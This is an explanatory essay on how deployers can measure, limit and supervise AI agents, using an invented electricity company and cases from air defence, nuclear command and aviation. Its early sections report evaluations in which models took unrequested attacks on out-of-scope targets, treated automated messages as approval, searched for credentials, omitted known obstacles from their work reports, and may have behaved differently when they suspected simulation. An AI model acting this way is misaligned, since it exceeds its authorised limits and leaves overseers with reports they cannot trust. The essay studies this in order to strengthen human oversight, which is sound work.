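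The remedy is to test the agents on the deployer's own jobs, preferably on a copy of its systems, with the permissions, instructions and safeguards they will have in service. Even this will miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught them, so it suspended access and built new tests. The trial should also separate harmless failures from harmful ones. A time horizon does not distinguish an agent that gives up on a repair from one that shuts down the wrong server, because both have failed the task.

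### How often it goes beyond its instructions

One measure of this comes from AISI's July exercise, in which AISI counted 19 out-of-scope cases across 122 runs of seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI treated the matter as a security incident and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

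AISI has also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation, and OpenAI summarised the work in the model's system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which other AI models simulated the response of every tool, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

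On 28 September, AISI published a further set of simulations, run with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI found the opposite order in its own test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

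| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet access, July | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | not reported |
| Simulation, instructions silent on internet access | not reported | 60 of 499 runs (12%) |
| Simulation, internet access explicitly ruled out | not reported | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| Simulation, safeguards off, published 28 September | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Developer's own test, difficult or impossible tasks | 48% | 0% |

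The results depend on the task, the safeguards and the exact instructions, so no single row should be treated as the model's rate. Changing the instructions alone cut Astra's rate by a factor of about 30, which is useful to deployers because clearer instructions take little effort. But the rate was still 2 in 500, so technical controls should also block an agent from any network it must never enter.

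The tests probably overstate the risk in ordinary work in some respects. An agent doing a hard hacking exercise has reasons to look for another way in, which it would not have when restarting a server, and most customers use models with the safeguards on. OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is closer to everyday use, and in it Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

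Simulation makes the results harder to interpret. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in them. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, the tests are weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope, so this possibility is not very reassuring. A deployed system also works for months and meets situations no tester thought of, so the rate could be higher in the field than in tests.

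The system card also reports that Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated message. A deployer should check whether its agents treat an automatic "request received" message as approval.

The record for each scope test should include the number of runs, the type of task, the wording of the limits, the safeguards in use, and whether the setting was live or simulated.

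### A record for the invented network operator

The invented electricity company might write the following record for the agents that repair its billing servers:

- Reach: the billing servers and their monitoring tools. A shared maintenance account also opens two control-room computers, which nobody intended.
- Ability: the agents can restart servers, change settings and delete files. Through the shared account they could lock control-room staff out.
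- Reliability: on a copy of the billing network, 291 of 300 trial restarts worked (97%), but only 71 of 100 changes to settings did.
- Going beyond instructions: in 3 of the 400 trials, an agent tried to use a system that the repair order did not mention.

The hypothetical company can close the shared account, which fixes the problem in the first entry, before it writes any rules. The third entry suggests treating restarts and changes to settings differently.

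The company also needs to know how many serious errors to expect. Suppose it defines a serious error as an action that interrupts service or that staff cannot undo within an hour. Each agent takes 480 actions a day, so 12 agents take 5,760 a day and 40,320 a week. If one action in 10,000 is a serious error, the company should expect about four serious errors a week. The calculation multiplies the number of agents by 480 actions, by seven days and by the error rate, with these results:

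| Serious errors per action | 1 agent | 12 agents | 24 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4 a week | 40 a week | 81 a week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.34 a week | 4 a week | 8 a week |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 a week | 0.4 a week | 0.8 a week |

Doubling the number of agents doubles the errors, even if every agent is as reliable as before. At this volume, even a very low error rate can be too high. To get down to one serious error a year with 12 agents, the company would need a rate of about one in 2.1 million actions.

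A small pilot could easily be misleading. A single agent that averages one serious error in 10,000 actions has about an even chance of making none in two weeks of work. The 400 trials in the invented record are also far too few to establish such a rate, and working out how many would be enough is part of testing the procedures.

The four errors a week are an average, and they may not arrive evenly. All 12 agents run the same model, so a misleading fault report could cause the same mistake in each of them within minutes. The average also doesn't show which actions the errors occur in. Only a quarter of actions need approval, so if errors were spread evenly over all actions, three of the four would be in actions that nobody approves.

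The company has to estimate its error rate from its own trials and logs. It can't use AISI's percentages in this calculation because AISI counted whole runs of a hacking exercise, while the company is counting single actions in routine repairs. Multiplying 5,760 actions by 29.2% would give an absurd result of nearly 1,700 attacks a day.

### When the model changes

An accurate record can become wrong within a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For the invented company, this could mean more repair reports that leave out a problem the agent knew about. If staff judged success by those reports, the recorded reliability figure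 might even go up.

A better overall score can hide a change of this sort. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received fewer misbehaviour flags than Sol in total, but more for searching for credentials. A company that relied on the total would conclude that the upgrade was safer everywhere. Socket sells security software and so has an interest in such findings, but this one is worth checking on any network where people leave passwords in files.

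The measurements also change. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January after enlarging its set of tasks, and in March it corrected an error that had affected its figures. A record that quotes an outside score should therefore give the date and the version of the test.

The simplest rule is to tie each record to a named version of the model, along with its tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards, and to treat the record as expired when any of these changes. Some changes require repeating only some of the checks. If the invented company closes the shared maintenance account, it only has to recheck what the agents can reach and confirm that repairs still work. A new model affects what the agents can do, how reliably they do it and how often they exceed their instructions, so the company would have to repeat all the trials. Until then, it should keep using the old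 version if the supplier still offers it.

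## Deciding which decisions the system may take alone

An authority table lists what a system may do, as distinct from the capability record, which lists what it can do. For each type of action, the table gives who or what decides and under which limits. Managers can leave much of this unwritten for human staff, who pick up what the organisation cares about and can explain how they understand a task. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can count on an AI agent to do the same, so its owners have to write down their rules, limits and reasons before it starts work. Approving every action would remove the benefit of using an agent, and reviewing patterns of actions comes too late for harm that builds up over many small steps.

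### Building the table

The rows come from the capability record and include any unintended abilities. Each row should be narrow enough that mistakes within it have similar consequences. "Change a setting" is too broad if one setting controls the colour of a screen and another controls the temperature at which a pump shuts down.

For each row, the person building the table asks five questions:

- How bad would an error be? The worst plausible result matters more than the usual one.
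- Can someone undo it? A backup counts only if staff have restored from it before and can do so before the damage spreads.
- How much time is there? The comparison is with the time a person needs to understand the problem, which is longer than the time needed to press a button.
- How clear is the situation? A familiar fault with one known cause is different from an alarm that could mean several things.
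- Could a person be reached, including at night or when communications fail?

The answers lead to one of four levels of authority. A system can act alone when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. It can act within limits when an error would matter but limiting the number, location, duration or value of its actions would contain the damage. It should ask first when an error would be serious and someone has time to answer. There are some actions it should never take, and the deployer should also remove the permissions that make them possible.

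The severity and reversibility of a possible error should determine whether a system may act without asking. The time available and whether anyone can be reached then determine whether asking is practical. Averaging the answers as scores would be a mistake, because a short deadline does not make a disastrous error more acceptable. If an error would be serious and nobody could answer in time, the deployer can authorise a smaller action that staff can reverse, such as disconnecting a computer instead of wiping it. If no such action is available, the deployer has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from waiting.

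Some published schemes use part of this method. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a companion volume on managing AI agents. It describes a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval for high-stakes decisions, for irreversible actions, when the agent behaves unusually, and at boundaries the user has set. It also describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Neither list covers whether anyone is available to answer, which matters much more for an agent that works overnight than for one whose user is at the screen.

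### How armed forces limit permission to fire

Air-defence units have three standing levels of permission to fire, called weapons control orders. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Air defense crews may fire on an aircraft that nobody can identify under a "weapons free" order, but not under "weapons tight". An authority table needs a similar default for unclear cases, because otherwise the designers will have chosen one without telling anybody. Commanders can change the weapons control order quickly without touching the equipment, and can set different orders for different areas or types of aircraft. In US Army practice, a subordinate commander may usually tighten the order but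 not loosen it. This would be a good rule for AI systems too, since a supervisor who is worried about an agent should not need permission to restrict it.

A crew under "weapons free" still has to follow the rules of engagement, such as those on what counts as a hostile act and how certain an identification must be.

Commanders can also authorise attacks in advance. US forces use a "kill box", a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up. Such permission usually needs limits on area, time and type of target. The area limit restricts where a mistake can happen. The time limit matters because the commander's information goes out of date as troops move and civilians return. The target limit excludes everything else in the area from attack.

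Leaving out one of these limits can make the others much less useful. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relates a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten drones flew towards the front line, instructed to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. If the account is accurate, the location was almost the only protection for anyone else there.

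### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because the answers to the five questions conflict. An error would be catastrophic and permanent, which is a reason to ask the most senior person available. But a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, warning systems have produced false alarms, and the attack might kill the president or cut communications.

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, described this in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) as the "always/never" problem. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off otherwise. Giving more people launch authority makes the weapons more likely to work when ordered, but also more likely to go off without an order. Locks and extra approvals make both less likely.

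In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved advance authority for some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for a presidential decision. This authority reduced what the Soviet Union could gain from a surprise attack on Washington. Detailed instructions were issued by the end of 1959, and the documents stayed secret until the 1990s. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander facing a large Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the White House, which could happen simply because a telephone line had failed.

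Any rule that gives a system more authority when it loses contact is risky, because a fault or an enemy can cut the connection. The safer default is for authority to stay the same or shrink, with any exception written down separately and kept very narrow.

Control over the weapons themselves was also loose. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 found American nuclear weapons very lightly guarded. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. With the locks, soldiers could keep a weapon near the front but could not arm it without a code from their superiors.

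The locks did not end advance delegation. Lyndon Johnson approved revised instructions for it in 1964, and a government can give a commander the codes as well as the authority. The Navy's missile submarines went without such locks for decades, largely because the Navy doubted it could get a code to a submerged boat in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the Air Force had disabled a safeguard against unauthorized launches.

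AI deployers can borrow the practice of separating permission from ability. If an agent must ask before deleting data, it should not already hold the password for deleting it. Approval can release a credential that works once, for that action only. This is safer than relying on the agent to wait, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated message as permission to go ahead.

### When a machine and a person disagree

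An authority table must also specify whether to follow the person or the machine when their instructions differ. The aviation industry learned this from a mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002.

A Tupolev passenger jet was flying west at 36,000 feet, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet was flying north at the same height. One controller in Zurich was covering two screens about ten feet apart. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When a collision is about 35 seconds away, it issues a "resolution advisory" to each crew. The two advisories fit together, so if one crew is to climb, the other is to descend. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, gives the sequence:

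| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders a descent | No order from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew descends | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew descends |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | Crew continues down |
| 21:35:10 | Crew continues down | TCAS advises a faster descent, and the crew complies |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the crew continues down | Crew continues down |
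| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out twice that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The first time, a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either aircraft's advisory. The Boeing's crew reported its descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was busy with a third aircraft on the other screen.

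BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, blamed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against its TCAS instruction. It also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing operator's manual instructed pilots to follow TCAS. According to the FAA, investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they had learned.

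A rule that both crews follow the controller over TCAS probably would not have prevented the collision. The controller had given the Boeing crew no instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory, so they would still have descended. A rule that both crews follow TCAS would have sent the aircraft in opposite directions.

There had been earlier warnings. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS advised a climb, while a DC-10 was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The pilots avoided a collision at the last moment, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, described several more cases in which a poor response to an advisory had reduced safety. The bulletin was still being prepared when the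 Überlingen collision happened.

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, had already set out the right rule in its 1997 training guidance, which was that pilots should follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. ICAO (2002) pointed this out in a letter to governments, but the guidance had not led to consistent manuals. After the collision, German investigators recommended putting that priority into the main international rules, and ICAO approved new operating procedures for 2003. Under ICAO's amended text, pilots must follow an advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over the advisory.

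ICAO gave the priority because controllers may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory, and because paired advisories reduce the risk only if neither crew acts against its advisory. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, adds that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than TCAS, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

These reasons apply to a device with one narrow job, better information than the controller and no time for discussion. Speed alone does not make them apply to an AI agent. For most agents, a person's instruction should prevail, but a rule that the human always decides is incomplete. At Überlingen, several people were involved, and the one giving the order had the worst information. The table should therefore specify which person or system prevails in each situation, and everyone affected should train on the same version.

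### The case for wider delegation, and the case against

Speed is the most familiar argument for letting machines decide more. It is convincing when a missile is seconds away, but much weaker for an attack that someone has planned for hours. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger officer who argues for keeping people in lethal decisions, concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace.

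Jamming is another reason to let a drone act alone, because an enemy can block the radio link to its operator, and a drone that needs constant instructions may then be useless. But, as Outlook India (2026) explains, a drone can find its way by camera while a person still chooses what it attacks. Ukraine's defence ministry says its new interceptor drones work roughly this way. The operator selects an incoming drone and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor can then complete the attack. Jamming therefore justifies letting a machine finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen. It justifies letting the machine choose the target itself only if the target appears after contact is lost, and even then the attacker can often wait or call off the mission.

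Systems also often outnumber the people who supervise them. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. If she approved each one, she would be doing much of the work herself. This seems to be the best argument for delegation in civilian work, where most actions are minor and staff can reverse many of them. It supports letting the agent send routine replies, but not letting it submit her resignation.

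Opponents point out that software makes errors its designers did not expect, and a person might recognise such an error at once. People make bad errors too. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised his platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all appeared to confirm an enemy position. The platoon attacked the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks a system that flagged contradictions in the information might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision.

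His main concern is judgment about civilians. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that software can match the image to patterns but cannot understand the scene. He goes further and claims that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment in close ground combat. That is hard to establish from one battle, especially one in which human judgment failed. Settling it would require comparing the mistakes people and machines make in the same kinds of scene, and nobody could ethically do much of that on a battlefield. Until there is good evidence, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to remove the person.

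Hitting an object accurately is a different skill from deciding whether to attack it, so a very accurate drone can still destroy the wrong car. Supporters of drones that choose their own targets sometimes answer objections by citing precision, which is only the first skill. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation, reports that these drones can hunt objects more precisely than a human pilot could.

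The remaining objection is that software cannot take responsibility for a decision, as Ramos did when he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Baum and colleagues reply that whoever sets an agent's rules should answer for what it does, even when not at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. This seems right, but it works only if that person can be identified. Each row of an authority table that lets a system act without asking should therefore include the name of the manager who approved it.

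### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, says that operators are believed to have programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software would pick the exact object to hit, probably a propane tank. The drone instead hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*.

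The evidence for autonomy is fairly good but comes from one side of the war. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six drones transmitted no radio signals. As Rzeczpospolita notes, this alone would not prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also follow a programmed route. The better evidence is an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer that held code and images of the terrain. According to the experts who examined it, the code was trained to recognise particular targets. Journalists saw such computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account.

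If the account is right, the arguments for delegation do little to justify the design. A petrol station does not move, so the need for speed was no reason to let the drone choose what to hit when it arrived. Jamming might explain the missing radio link, but an operator could have marked a particular tank on an image before launch. The shortage of operators is more relevant because Russia launched these drones in waves, but marking a target once takes far less work than flying a drone the whole way.

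The arguments against delegation fit the case better, though not perfectly. Hitting a wall looks like a failure of navigation, and a human pilot could have made the same mistake. People also made the most important decision, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. But software trained to find propane tanks would not necessarily detect people standing beside them, and without a radio link nobody could call off the attack if people appeared. The five questions clearly show that no authority table should have permitted the attack: an error would kill people, nobody could undo it, there was plenty of time beforehand, civilians could arrive at any moment, and the drone was out of contact.

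Whoever chose the station, trained the software and ordered the launch still made decisions that a court could examine, if investigators can identify them.

### Extending authority as a system proves reliable

An authority table should change as evidence accumulates. Bengio and colleagues recommend "graduated autonomy", in which a deployer relaxes approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable. They advise matching approvals to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking.

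Anthropic measured how people use its agents and found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt more often. The agents also check in more as tasks become more complex. This suggests that oversight can change form as people gain experience, although it does not establish that experienced users catch as many mistakes.

The principle is sensible, but it doesn't include a figure for how much reliability is enough. The report itself concludes that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy. A deployer will have to fill in several details.

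The record of approved actions can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because a supervisor may have corrected its mistakes before they took effect. The deployer should therefore judge the agent by what it proposed rather than by what happened, and let it act alone only on the types of action it has handled well. Some actions should still require approval however well the agent performs, because a reliable agent is less likely to make an irreversible error but the error would be just as harmful.

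The system's authority also has to be easy to take back. A deployer might require months of results and a senior signature to loosen the limits on a type of decision, but let any supervisor tighten them immediately. A new version of the model should start again under the stricter limits.

### A table for the invented network operator

The invented electricity company can now replace its supplier's default settings with choices of its own. Assume that its shift manager is on duty all night, and that the company has closed the shared account that opened the control-room computers. Its table for the agents that repair billing servers might look like this:

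| Type of action | If it goes wrong | Time and clarity | Authority | Actions per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and run checks | Little harm | Not urgent, usually clear | Act alone | 9 |
| Restart a server | Short interruption that staff can fix | Urgent, usually clear | Act within limits: only while its backup is running, with one retry | 4 |
| Clear temporary files | Minor loss that staff can restore | Not urgent, clear | Act within limits: listed folders only | 2 |
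| Change a setting | Possibly a long interruption | Can usually wait, often unclear | Ask first | 4 |
| Delete billing records | Possibly permanent loss | Can wait | Ask first, after a fresh backup | 1 |
| Disconnect a server that seems to be under attack | Interruption that staff can reverse | Very urgent, often unclear | Act within limits: one server, then alert the shift manager | Rare |
| Create accounts or change passwords | Could lock staff out | Can wait | Never | 0 |
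| Use a control-room computer | Could interrupt the electricity supply | Varies | Never | 0 |

The two "ask first" rows account for the 5 hourly actions that need approval. The other 15 go ahead without it, though 6 of those have limits.

The limits on restarts matter because the agents can make so many. Twelve agents each making 4 restarts an hour would make 1,152 a day. In the company's invented trials 3% of restarts failed, so about 35 would fail each day. That is tolerable if a backup keeps each service running, but not if a failed restart stops customers from paying their bills.

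Changes to settings are a bigger problem. The agents would propose 48 an hour, and if these failed at the same rate as in the trials, 29%, about 14 of them would not work. The shift manager might not be able to tell which ones, so approval alone is a poor safeguard. The company would do better to let the agents propose fewer changes until their success rate improves.

The limit on disconnecting servers has to cover all the agents together. If each of the 12 agents could disconnect one server, a single false alarm could take down 12 servers. The agents therefore need a shared counter that blocks a second disconnection until the shift manager has looked at the first.

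If an agent and a technician disagree, the technician's instruction should prevail, because the agents have no special information comparable to what TCAS has. The exception is the equipment that automatically cuts power to a damaged line. Neither of them should be able to delay the shutoff to finish a repair.

The hypothetical company could later split the settings row. If the agents reliably adjusted log file sizes for several months, the company could let them do so within limits without asking, while still requiring them to ask before changing any other setting. The manager who approved the change would sign the new row and give it an expiry date.

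## Choosing the supervisor's role: Patriot and Aegis air defence

An authority table specifies when a system needs human approval, but requiring approval helps only if the person giving it can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The US Army and Navy have decades of experience with this problem from their air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis respectively. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them, and can launch interceptors without a human command. The two services taught their crews to rely on the computer to different degrees, and both services have shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

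Reviewing a launch afterwards cannot bring back an aircraft, so the supervisor should either approve each launch or watch and interrupt when necessary. Patriot supports both roles, with a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must authorise each engagement and an automatic mode in which the system engages unless the operator intervenes. These modes are at roughly levels five and six on the ten-level scale of automation that Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, borrow from the engineer Thomas Sheridan.

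### Why Patriot had an automatic mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the company had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s missile-defence system designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the radar picture more ambiguous. When it entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

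That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting a Scud takes too many steps in too little time for an operator to direct each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley urged caution in a 1992 paper, but he says his arguments had no effect. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

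### Three incidents in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft is meant to answer automatically. It received no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

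The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery could send an encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used.

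The computer had already treated the missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew made its own IFF check, it was therefore largely repeating the computer's test. A better check would have used other information, such as the wider view of the airspace at battalion headquarters. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. (The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means without a direct link to headquarters, not in automatic mode.)

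The British inquiry puts the time the crew had at about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure probably deserves more weight, since investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. A minute might have allowed one quick question over the relay.

Waiting might also have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that the crew was fully trained and had followed the rules for self-defence. A US Central Command report quoted by FlightGlobal calls the operators "newly trained". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a new crew can complete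 a course that includes little training on false alarms.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed it with a missile, causing no casualties. The Patriot crew had not fired. Unclassified accounts give little detail about what the crew saw or which mode the system was in. Ding reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often.

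The third incident happened about a week later, under a procedure that commanders had introduced after the loss of the Tornado to add a second check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Patriot then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Radar interference had created the track. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when several worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed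 the pilot.

The standby procedure had made a launcher setting serve as an approval step, which left no safe way to get ready without also approving a launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the board judged the evidence with hindsight. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken launch less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. Iraq fired no more of them, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them.

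### Why most alarms can be false

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It counted nine ballistic missile attacks on the areas Patriot was defending and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

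With so many friendly flights, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the system recognises all nine missiles and misreads one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile. It then raises 41 false alarms and 9 true ones. Of the 50 alarms, 41 are false, or 82%. The result changes considerably with the error rate and the number of real missiles:

| Friendly sorties misread | Enemy missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
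|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 41 | 4% |

As the last row shows, a crew that trusted every alarm would usually be right in an attack by hundreds of missiles. The Defense Science Board also said that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

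The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption. The calculation also gives each sortie one chance of being misread, but many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several batteries that each had many chances to misread them. Errors also cluster, because an aircraft with broken IFF is at risk of being misread throughout its flight. Finally, the calculation leaves out tracks created by interference, which led to the loss of the F/A-18.

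The actual record was better than the 82% example. According to Hawley, US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war, nine against missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. It is a coincidence that 18 and 82 add up to 100. The 18% covers only launches, so it excludes any false alarms that crews rejected. Ding gives 3 in 12, or 25%, because he includes the encounter with the F-16. Hawley's figure is the better measure of wrong launches, since Patriot did not fire at the F-16.

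A supervisor's value depends largely on the detection rate, the share of a system's wrong actions the supervisor catches. In the one-in-1,000 example, a crew that caught 90% of false alarms would still fire on about four friendly aircraft. To expect to fire on no more than one, it would have to catch 40 of the 41 false alarms, or 98%, without rejecting any of the nine real missiles. Few crews could do that in a minute with an incomplete view of the sky.

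### How operating became supervising

Patriot's first crews mostly operated the weapon themselves. As the Army added automation, crews increasingly supervised the computer that operated it and stepped in when it failed. Hawley writes that this happened gradually over 25 years, while procedures, training and staffing stayed much as they were. The designers left crews the tasks the computer could not handle, but paid little attention to what those tasks would be or whether people could reasonably do them.

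The new job was harder in some ways because a supervisor, unlike someone following aircraft by hand, may have only seconds to work out what is in the sky after a long quiet shift. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's study, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and its own board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills". Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the training did not cover this.

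Hawley concludes in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The crew can withhold approval or stop a launch, but it does not know when to do so. The comparison of Patriot and Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) supports him. It reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Those crews formally had the strictest supervisory role, but it did not prevent the mistaken engagements.

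These incidents are too few to show how much better an expert crew would have done. Hawley himself doubts that training would be enough. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. But he isn't against automatic modes. Operators who insist on approving each launch could be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

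### How the Navy used Aegis

Aegis does a similar job from ships, and its controls are comparable to Patriot's. Kahn and colleagues match them as follows:

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
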